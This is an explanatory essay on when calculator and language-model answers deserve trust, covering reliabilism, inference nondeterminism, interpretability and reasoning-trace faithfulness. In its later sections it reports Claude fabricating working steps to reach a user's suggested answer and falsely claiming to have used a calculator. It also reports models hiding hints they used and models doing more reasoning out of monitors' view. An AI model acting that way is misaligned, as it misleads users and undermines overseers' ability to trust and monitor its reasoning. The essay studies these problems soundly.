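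Skill with numbers may help people notice that a calculator's answer differs from their own without giving them the confidence to trust their own answer. This may reconcile the 1980 result with the finding that more numerate students were more suspicious. The instructions in the 1980 experiment also encouraged people to defer to the calculator by presenting it as the way to check an estimate.

McCulloch, Kenney and Keene (2013), in *What to Trust*, asked 111 pupils in advanced calculus classes at four American high schools to imagine solving a problem on their own, then checking it with a graphing calculator and getting a different answer. Sixty said they would trust the calculator, 39 their own work and 12 neither. Their choices were not significantly related to how their teachers rated their ability. What the pupils said they would do may differ from what they do in an exam or at home.

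Most of those who chose the calculator said they were likely to make careless errors by hand. Thirteen cited the calculator's strengths, such as not making mistakes. Many of those who trusted their own work worried about pressing the wrong key. The hidden steps gave at least one pupil a reason to be more critical of the calculator. *Deciding What to Trust*, an earlier report on the same survey by McCulloch, Kenney and Keene, quotes this pupil, who preferred their own answer partly because the calculator "does not show all the steps".

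### Wrong answers from a working calculator

Trusting a normal calculator is reasonable because it hardly ever gets the arithmetic wrong, and anyone who checked every sum would spend a lot of time confirming right answers. MiNDFOOD's *Do You Trust Your Calculator?* points out that the students in LaCour and colleagues' studies had no reason to suspect their calculators and lost nothing by trusting them.

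Mistakes in what people type are a more realistic danger. Retyping a problem will often reveal a typing error, but it won't reveal that someone has chosen the wrong calculation, because the calculator will just repeat it. An estimate can catch both kinds of mistake if the person understands the problem. About 15 per cent of the students in the three studies did not know how to work out 15 per cent of 21.

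In Studies 2 and 3, the calculator worked properly when students had to simplify −5.25², but nearly everyone got the answer wrong. By convention, the square applies only to 5.25 and the minus sign comes afterwards, so the answer is −27.5625. Just 7 of 120 students in Study 2 and 9 of 122 in Study 3 got it right. Most multiplied 5.25 by itself on the calculator and submitted the positive result, while others entered −5.25 × −5.25, which gives the same number. Repeating either calculation would have produced 27.5625 again, and an estimate of 5 × 5 = 25 would have seemed to confirm it.

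## When an answer can be trusted without seeing how it was produced

Few people who use a calculator could follow what its circuits do. *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?* (Boykis, 2024) describes how a calculator converts the digits to binary, stores the number until someone presses an operation key, and then computes the result with variations on binary addition. A shopkeeper who knows none of this can still sensibly trust the total, for reasons that also apply to some chatbot answers but not all.

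### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Philosophers of science met this problem with computer simulations, which run through far more steps than a person could check. Humphreys (2009) called it epistemic opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Under this definition, a process is opaque to a person who does not know every part of it that bears on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if no human could ever know all those parts.

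Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that following a process requires both access to its steps and the ability to check them all in a finite time. Someone who knows a computer's hardware thoroughly could justify every step of a program that displays "hello world". The same person could have access to every step of a climate simulation in a printout, but could never finish checking them. If people had to follow every step to trust a result, nobody would be justified in believing the results of most scientific computing.

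Durán and Formanek's answer is computational reliabilism, which they adapt from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true results. Goldman's example is an espresso machine, which the person drinking the coffee doesn't need to look inside. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next will be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable one may just have been luck.

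They do need some reason to think the machine is reliable. Goldman's theory does not ask for one, but Durán and Formanek do, because scientists have to defend their methods. They list four sources of evidence:

- tests of the program against the mathematics it is supposed to carry out, and against measurements of the real world
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures
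- the knowledge of experts

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own, since an expert's view may be idiosyncratic, and they consider the tests stronger. Each source must itself be reliable. For example, a simulation that starts from a random arrangement of people is no use if the program that generates the random numbers is faulty. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

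A calculator does well by these standards, at least for ordinary arithmetic. Its maker can test it against known rules, different models agree with one another, and people have used calculators for decades. The percent key does worse. Thimbleby keyed 10 + 20 % into three Casio calculators and got three different results, which was a good reason not to trust any of them without finding out which rule it used.

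### Reliable for which questions?

One objection to relying on a good record is that it may come from the wrong questions. *Beyond transparency* (2025), which applies computational reliabilism to algorithms in general, partly accounts for this in its definition of reliability. It adopts the philosopher William Alston's view that a reliable instrument usually gives good results over "an appropriate range of cases". *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) likewise equates the chance of forming a true belief with a model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations. It also argues that even an accurate model can fail to give its user knowledge, much as someone who knows only that most lottery tickets lose does not know that their own ticket has lost.

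Users can easily tell which problems are similar for a calculator. It uses the same procedure for 1994 − 1942 and 1995 − 1942, so success on one is good evidence that it will get the other right. Similar questions are much harder to identify for a chatbot. Two history questions may look alike to a user even though thousands of documents describe one event and hardly any describe the other.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) separates a model's general reliability from its reliability in a particular subject. General reliability depends on the mix of questions people ask. Suppose a chatbot answers 99 per cent of arithmetic questions correctly but only 60 per cent of questions about recent events. Someone who asks nine arithmetic questions for every one about recent events will get a correct answer about 95 per cent of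 the time, while someone who asks equal numbers of each will get one about 80 per cent of the time. Neither overall figure is a good guide to whether a given answer about recent events is right.

### Three grounds for trust

A person can have good reason to trust an answer because they followed the steps that produced it, because they know the system has been reliable on similar questions, or because they checked the result itself.

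A reader can check long division on paper by following the steps, and can check a chatbot's answer the same way if the reply includes a complete argument that the reader can follow. A valid argument supports its conclusion even if the model's internal computation was different. But checking each step takes time and often expertise, and calculator users normally skip it to get an answer faster.

Judging an answer by the tool's known record takes no extra checking, because someone has already tested the tool. The record has to cover the right kind of question and the current version of the product. This matters more for a chatbot than for a calculator, whose circuit never changes, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight.

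Checking a result does not require knowing how it was produced, so it works even for a stranger's guess. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes many attempts by hand. If someone suggests 89 and 97, a single multiplication shows whether they are correct. Many checks establish less. An estimate can show that a calculator's answer is far too large, but not that the last digit is right.

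### Hard to find and quick to check

A mathematical discovery made with AI in July 2026 shows how much people can establish by checking a result. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so two different inputs can never give the same output.

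Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, sets out a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere, although these three inputs all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Readers can check part of this themselves. If the input is (*x*, *y*, *z*), the last number in the output is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. The first input has *x* = 0, so the result is 0. The second gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 and the third gives −2 − 4.5 + 6.5, both of which are also 0. The formulas for the other two output numbers are longer but need only the same kind of arithmetic. Confirming the determinant takes algebra that is routine for a mathematician or a computer.

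Finding the map was much harder. Tao counts 1,299 equations that had to hold for the determinant to be constant, while a typical polynomial of the same degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients that can vary. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. But once Claude had found it, people could establish that the conjecture is false in three dimensions (it remains open in two) without knowing how Claude found the map or how often Claude is right about algebra.

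A computer can also do the checking. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the map with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Other people published checks in Lean, a similar program, on the day of the announcement. Relying on such a check means trusting the proof checker, which does a much narrower job than a language model and has its own track record. The reader must also check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because the program will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

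A verified answer can still be hard to understand. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen note that the AI supplied the counterexample without an explanation. They found simple properties that explain which terms appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of those terms.

Few answers to everyday questions can be checked this easily. To find out whether a chatbot's summary has left out something important, a person has to read the original, which they were hoping to avoid.

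### How a calculator and a language model compare

Five properties affect how easily a user can establish that either machine deserves trust.

| | Calculator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Written specification** | The rules of arithmetic, plus a manual for special keys | No complete set of rules for what counts as a right answer |
| **Repeatability** | The same keys give the same result from the same starting state | The same question can get different answers |
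| **Pattern of errors** | Rare faults, which usually recur with the same input | Uneven, with failures on easy questions as well as hard ones |
| **Range of tasks** | Arithmetic and a fixed set of functions | Almost anything a person can ask in words |
| **Ease of checking** | An estimate or a reverse calculation is often enough | From a few seconds to longer than doing the task by hand |

Without a specification, the other differences are harder to deal with. Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can prove that 0.5 × 0.9 is not 3.45, but no comparable rules determine whether a letter is tactful or a summary is fair. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* treats even how to define a failure as an open research problem.

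The range of tasks matters because a track record covers only the tasks someone has tested. A company could test a four-function calculator on every operation it offers, though not on every pair of numbers. It couldn't test a chatbot on every task, because no one can list everything people will ask it.

A language model can gain some of a calculator's reliability by using one. If it runs code to add up a bill, the addition is as dependable as a calculator's, but the user still has to check that the model entered the right numbers and chose the right operation.

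### Why the same question can get different answers

Random choice is the most obvious reason a chatbot's answers vary. Developers can switch this off by setting a control called the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. Even then, the same question often gets different answers.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces the remaining variation to the way servers handle many users at once. Computers round most of the numbers in a language model to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

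A server groups requests from different users into batches, which are larger when the server is busier. The software divides up its additions differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the results. Usually this has no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can affect which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, although none of their text gets into it.

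Thinking Machines Lab gave the large model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so the responses first differed only in wording.

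After the researchers changed the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, the faster of its two versions took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another widely available system for running language models adopted the method.

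*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the processors, could change a model's accuracy as well as its wording. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer were especially sensitive, because a small early difference could change the reasoning that followed.

Fixing the server doesn't stop a model from giving different answers when people phrase the same question differently. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on several paraphrases of each benchmark question. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to 15 to 30 per cent of the questions.

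*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a similar test of 21 models on 902 school mathematics problems. The median model solved 93.8 per cent of the problems in their original wording, but failed 18 per cent of those under at least one rewording. Of the problems it first got wrong, it solved 64 per cent under at least one rewording, but only 28 per cent under most rewordings. Rewording a question after a strange answer can therefore help, but a user who gets two different answers still has to work out which to believe.

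Repeatability is also weak evidence that an answer is right. A chatbot that always gave the same false date would be repeatable, and so is a calculator that always shows 150 for 10 + 20 %. Repeatability does help other people reproduce an error and look for its cause.

### A rare fault in a calculating machine

In 1994 the American mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's new Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. For example, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the processor gave about 1.33374. It divided using a built-in table of values, and five entries in the table were wrong. Intel estimated that dividing two random numbers would give a wrong result about once in nine billion attempts.

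An excellent record did not help someone whose numbers were among the exceptions, and nothing on the screen distinguished a wrong result from a right one. Checking the result did reveal the error, though. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying the answer by 3,145,727 should give back 4,195,835, but on the faulty chip it came out 256 too low. Because the same numbers produced the same error each time, engineers could trace it to the table, and programmers could write software that avoided it.

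### Strong models with uneven reliability

Language models still make errors, but no longer because they are generally bad at mathematics. In 2024, they got basic arithmetic wrong often enough that Boykis questioned using them for it at all. By late 2026, AI had helped disprove the long-standing Jacobian conjecture and make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Yet models can still fail at things most people find easy.

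Claude, for example, gave a wrong answer about its own maker's discovery. A couple of days after the Jacobian counterexample appeared, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had previously believed the conjecture. Claude replied that the premise was wrong because nobody had found a counterexample, probably because its training data ended before the discovery and it did not search for news. A user who assumed that a system able to disprove the conjecture must know it is false would have been misled.

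Researchers have tried to measure this unevenness with easy questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed mislabelled and ambiguous questions from existing tests, so that any remaining errors would be the models' own. Almost every model of the time still made simple mistakes on almost every test, except some of the simplest arithmetic ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so readers can see whether a model that answers one can also answer the others.

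The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When scored on being right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, they averaged only 86 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. These models could solve at least one version of every problem, so they had the basic ability. Weaker models had much larger gaps, up to 80 percentage points, between what they could do at least once and what they could do every time.

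We would expect some of this fall from simple probability. If a model has a 97 per cent chance of being right on each try, and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. The lower figure is still more useful to somebody who wants to hand over a repeated task and stop checking the answers.

The scores do not measure how often chatbots fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each group from an original question that at least one of five existing models had got wrong in four tries, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. This makes the test good at finding weaknesses but unrepresentative of what people ask. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a person who only types questions might see fewer errors. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*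 reports that leading models improved significantly on the test over six months.

### The dispute over "a calculator for words"

People who call a language model "a calculator for words" do not always mean that its answers can be trusted as much as a calculator's. Willison (2023), in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, used the phrase to discourage people from treating ChatGPT as a search engine. He advised using it to work on language, such as summarising, rewriting or pulling facts out of a text, and pasting in any facts it needed. Pasting in the facts also makes the answer easier to check, because the user already has the text it should match.

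Willison acknowledged that some chatbots could already search the web, which blurred the distinction, though even those sometimes added invented details to what they found. He also accepted an objection from the writer Andy Baio that calculators, unlike language models, give the same answer to the same input.

Anthony Bucci objected to the comparison more broadly in *Word calculators don't add up*, which Willison quotes. He argued that a calculator has a clearly defined set of uses, a clearly defined interface, and behaviour that people understand and expect, and that chatbots have none of these. This problem is harder to fix than the one Baio raised, because making a server's output repeatable would not give the model a limited set of tasks or a rule for what each answer should be.

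*Is the 'Calculator for Words' analogy useful for communicating about LLMs?* (2024) partly agrees with each of them. It concludes that the phrase helps steer people away from search-style questions but gives them little idea of how to use a language model well.

By 2025 the comparison had spread to people with a different purpose. Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’*, recalls a speaker at an education panel who asked what the fuss was about, since AI was like a calculator and "just a tool". Rodriguez Louro, a linguist at the University of Western Australia, gives five reasons why this misleads people:

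- Calculators do not make things up or try to persuade anyone.
- They do not raise the same ethical problems, such as the treatment of workers who sift through disturbing material.
- They do not undermine people's autonomy by offering to make everyday decisions for them.
- They do not favour mainstream English over other varieties.
- They do one narrow job, while a chatbot may act as an editor, a therapist or a companion.

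The points about invention, bias and range bear on whether an answer deserves trust. The ethical objection is about the harm done in making the product, and would apply even if every answer were correct. Rodriguez Louro also argues that the analogy makes it seem acceptable to adopt AI uncritically. That is possible, but the article does not test it.

In an article republished by ScienceAlert, Milak, a lecturer at Curtin University, accepts many of these criticisms but defends the phrase as a description of how language models work. Milak argues that human language use is itself statistical. English speakers say "strong tea" and not "powerful tea" because they have heard it far more often. Language models calculate the same kind of patterns, which is why their replies sound natural. Milak thinks that words like "thinking" and "reasoning" hide this from users.

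This is a fair defence of the word "calculator", but it gives no reason to trust the answers. How often a phrase is used is good evidence that it sounds right but much weaker evidence that a sentence containing it is true, so how natural a reply sounds is a poor test of its accuracy.

*The calculator analogy*, a paper by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, considers what schools can learn from comparing AI to a calculator. It presents the history of calculators as fairly reassuring. Across four meta-analyses, which combine many studies, calculators and other computer tools generally maintained or modestly improved students' mathematics. The gains were largest when teachers designed lessons around the calculator. Early research on language models in education also shows mostly positive effects, but many of the studies lasted only weeks and did not follow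 students afterwards.

Voinea and colleagues think the calculator analogy fails because a language model can take over more of the work. They divide a task into framing the problem, transforming the information and interpreting the result. A calculator only transforms the information. If friends want to split a restaurant bill, it can add and divide, but they have to decide which numbers to enter and what the answer means. A chatbot can do all three steps, and its polished reply may look finished, whereas a bare number would still need some thought.

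This also makes the answer harder to check. With a calculator, the friends can be confident in the result if they entered the right numbers and chose the right operation. If they give a chatbot a photograph of the bill and ask what each person owes, they also need to check whether it read every price correctly, whether it charged the wine to the right people, and whether it added a tip to a bill that already included one.

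## Which steps a language model hides

A chatbot asked for 36 + 59 can answer at once, write out some steps first, or pass the sum to a program that does the arithmetic. The user may see only "95" in every case, but the steps that produced it are different, and different things could have gone wrong.

### Answering directly

When a model answers at once, all the work happens in the computation that produces the next token, and none of it appears as text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, as it added 36 and 59. They found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which put the total near 92. The other used only the last digits, because the model had in effect memorised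 that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave the right answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9, which is the method children learn at school. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

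Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different ways the model learned to add and to explain addition. Training adjusted its weights until it produced correct sums, by whatever method worked. It learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, in which people describe carrying the one. A chatbot asked how it got an answer may therefore give a good description of how a person would have got it.

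### How the researchers traced the sum

The individual units of a language model are hard to interpret because each contributes to many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces Claude's internal activity using 30 million simpler parts, called features. Many features match something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. To see what the arithmetic features did, the researchers recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then mapped which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

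Such a map describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test their maps, the researchers changed features inside Claude itself and observed how its answers changed. In one test, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The map showed an intermediate step for Texas, a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered Sacramento.

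The researchers did a similar test of addition with a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude had to predict the year of publication, which was 1995, or 1959 + 36. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active here too, although the text contained no written sum. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as the map implied, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

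These tests are good evidence that the last-digit path exists, but they don't show that it accounts for the whole calculation. The researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. Even in those cases, they think they captured a small fraction of the model's computation. Their maps also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, which is sometimes the most important step.

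Other researchers have described arithmetic in language models differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that separate groups of neurons handle the hundreds, tens and units digits in parallel. It also cites a study by Nikankin and colleagues that found rules of thumb, each responding to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. No single account yet covers all these findings, but none of them describes the model working from right to left and carrying the one.

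### Writing out the steps first

Many models now write a reasoning trace, which is text they produce while working towards an answer. The software feeds each new token back into the model, so a model that has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" can use that line when it adds the tens. A trace can therefore help to produce the answer, unlike an explanation the user asks for afterwards. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes the trace as a place for the model to try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon what fails.

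A user who can see the steps can check them. If the model fails to carry the 1 and writes 3 + 5 = 8 for the tens, it will get 85, and the user can find the mistake. The user can also compare the first line with the original question, in case the model has used 63 instead of 36. But the steps still involve hidden computation, because the model produces "6 + 9 = 15" in the same way that it produces a direct answer.

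A language model can also work backward from an answer and write its steps as if it had worked forward. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated this, and then multiplied by 5 to get 4. The researchers examined the model's internal computation and found that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get the cosine it needed.

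The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so 0.8 could look like a rounded value. But when the researchers changed the answer that the user suggested, Claude consistently wrote steps that led to the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, Claude actually found the square root of 64 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

### Passing the sum to a program

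A chatbot that can run code might write `print(36 + 59)`, and the surrounding software would run it and return 95. The model may still enter 39 instead of 59, or copy the result wrongly into its reply.

A language model may also choose the wrong calculation. Suppose 36 people accept an invitation, 59 decline, and the host asks how many are coming. A program that adds the two numbers will correctly return 95, but the answer is 36.

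Users can check this only if the product shows the code and its result. Anthropic gives developers a record of each tool call and its result, separate from the model's prose, and an app's developer decides whether users see it. A model's statement that it used a calculator is much weaker evidence than this record. In another version of the cosine problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator when it had no access to one. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation inside the model and concluded that it was probably guessing, though their method could have missed one.

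| | What the user may see | What the user can check | Where an error can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer** | Only "95" | The result, for example with an estimate | A misread question, a wrong method or a wrong digit, all out of sight |
| **Written steps** | All the steps, a summary of them, or only "95" | Each visible step, and whether the answer follows from the last one | A misread number, a wrong formula, a slip in one step, or an answer that doesn't match the steps |
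| **Code or calculator** | The code and its result, or only "95" | The numbers and operation in the code, and whether the reply repeats the result | A misread question, a wrong formula in the code, or a mistake in copying the result |

### What products show of the reasoning

AI companies generally show users less reasoning than a model writes, and Anthropic has reduced the amount over time. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models returned a summary. By November 2026, Anthropic's guide listed no setting that would return the full reasoning from any model. On Claude 5 and later models, developers get no reasoning text unless they ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving the text out is that the answer starts to appear sooner, and that giving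 summaries instead of the full reasoning prevents misuse.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that covers models up to GPT-5.5, describes a similar policy. Developers can request a summary but not the full trace, which may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were hidden reasoning. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, still lists the summary option in a newer guide with examples for GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5, also offers developers summaries on request. OpenAI and Google charge for the full reasoning, which the developer never receives.

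When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it gave user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning as reasons for hiding that reasoning. Willison, who builds software with language models, was unhappy with the decision. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* later gave only safety as the reason.

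OpenAI does provide full traces from gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. But its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show those traces to the public, because they may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. It recommends summaries like those in ChatGPT, where another model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful parts.

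Withholding a trace is an example of the deliberate opacity that Burrell described. A summary of the trace could still leave out a part that affected the answer.

### Testing whether a trace is faithful

A trace is faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can rarely observe that process directly, so they usually look for inconsistencies in what the model does. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one method, asking logically contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. If it gives different reasoning each time, something other than the stated reasoning probably produced the answers.

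A more common test uses a planted hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, check whether its trace mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before companies trained models specifically to reason at length. They asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason step by step on 13 kinds of problem. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and others contained worked examples in which the right option was always (A). These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cues.

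Anthropic repeated the test on newer models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). It used six kinds of hint, including a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. These figures measure only how often the traces mentioned the hint, not whether the rest of each trace was accurate.

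A simple hint may also be a hard test of a trace, because a model can use the hint without writing anything down. In *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025), the research organisation METR tried hints too complicated for a model to use without working through them in writing. The traces nearly always showed that the model had used them. By the same reasoning, a trace is likely to reveal more about a long calculation than about 36 + 59.

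Researchers can also edit the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If someone changes "6 + 9 = 15" to "6 + 9 = 14" and the model's answer changes from 95 to 94, the answer probably depended on that line, but if it stays at 95, it probably didn't.

Models trained to reason seem to be more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* cites a study in which three such models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the study tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions. It also cites work by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that a model's reasoning trace may be more faithful than the answer that follows it. If so, products that show only the answer are hiding the more faithful record of the model's reasoning.

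Models may be doing more of their work outside the trace. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in the first long phase of training.

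### Checking a derivation as an argument

Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. That isn't how it found the answer, but each step it described was correct, and together the steps prove that the sum is 95.

The same applies to a summary. In an example from Anthropic's guide, someone asks for the largest whole number that divides both 1,071 and 462. The summary of Claude's reasoning contains three lines:

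- 1,071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the remainder, 147, and by the same argument, 21. Since 21 divides 147 exactly, it also divides 462 and 1,071, so 21 is their greatest common divisor. A reader can confirm this with a few multiplications, without knowing whether the summary left out any of Claude's full trace.

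Other summaries give the reader nothing to check. OpenAI's guide includes one for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary describes Paris as a well-known fact and mentions possibly adding a hint of the city's charm. This may be an accurate account of how the model decided what to write, but it contains no evidence that Paris is the capital, so someone who doubted the answer would have to look it up.

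Faithfulness matters most when the stated reasons don't settle the question. Suppose a manager tells a chatbot that they prefer one of two job applicants, then asks which is better. The reply may list true facts that support the manager's favourite, but other true facts might support the other applicant. Checking the facts would not show whether the manager's remark had determined the choice. The manager could find out more by asking again in new conversations, with and without the remark. They would need to try each version several times before concluding that the remark had made the difference, because a chatbot's answers can vary even when the prompt is the same.

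## How people decide whether to check an answer

The manager with two job applicants could test the chatbot by asking it the same question several times, but hardly anyone would do that to check a restaurant tip. Checking takes time and usually only confirms that the answer was right.

### A rule for when checking pays

A simple rule can illustrate the choice, though nobody works through it before using a chatbot. Checking pays when

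*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

- *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong
- *d* is the chance that a check would find the error
- *L* is the loss if the error gets through
- *c* is the cost of checking, in time and effort

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can cancel a hotel booking for free. If it wrongly says yes, they will lose £100. The chatbot quotes the clause it relied on, so they can compare the clause with the hotel's terms. Checking would take time that they value at £4 and would reveal 80 per cent of errors.

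If they expect the chatbot to be about as reliable as a calculator, they might put the chance of an error at 1 per cent. A check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × £100, or 80p, which is not worth £4 of their time. But if the chatbot is really wrong 10 per cent of the time, a check saves £8 on average, so it is worth making. The break-even point is an error rate of 5 per cent.

If the chatbot just says "yes", the customer has to find the terms without help, which takes £8 worth of time. They may read the terms for the wrong kind of room, so they would find only 40 per cent of errors.

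| | *p* | *d* | *L* | *c* | Average saving | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calculator-like expectation** | 1% | 0.8 | £100 | £4 | £0.80 | No |
| **True error rate** | 10% | 0.8 | £100 | £4 | £8 | Yes |
| **True error rate, clause not shown** | 10% | 0.4 | £100 | £8 | £4 | No |

A person may skip a check because they underestimate how often the answers are wrong, or because the check isn't worth the effort. Correcting their expectations would help in the first case, but in the second they need an easier way to check. Hidden computation makes answers harder to check, but it could also make people expect more errors, as it did for the pupil who distrusted a graphing calculator because it didn't show its steps.

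The rule leaves out the risk that a check will lead someone to reject a correct answer. It also treats *p* as known, but people can only act on their estimate of it. The models of reliance that Ibrahim and colleagues review include similar factors: how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake.

Ibrahim and colleagues also mention lawyers who unknowingly submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. Looking up a case is quick and likely to reveal whether it exists, and the stakes in court are high. By this rule, the lawyers should have checked even if they thought an error was very unlikely.

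### Judging an answer by how it reads

When people can't see how a system reached an answer, they can still see how long and well written the answer is and how confident it sounds. None of these is a dependable guide to whether the answer is correct. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can state invented facts in the same fluent, confident language as true ones.

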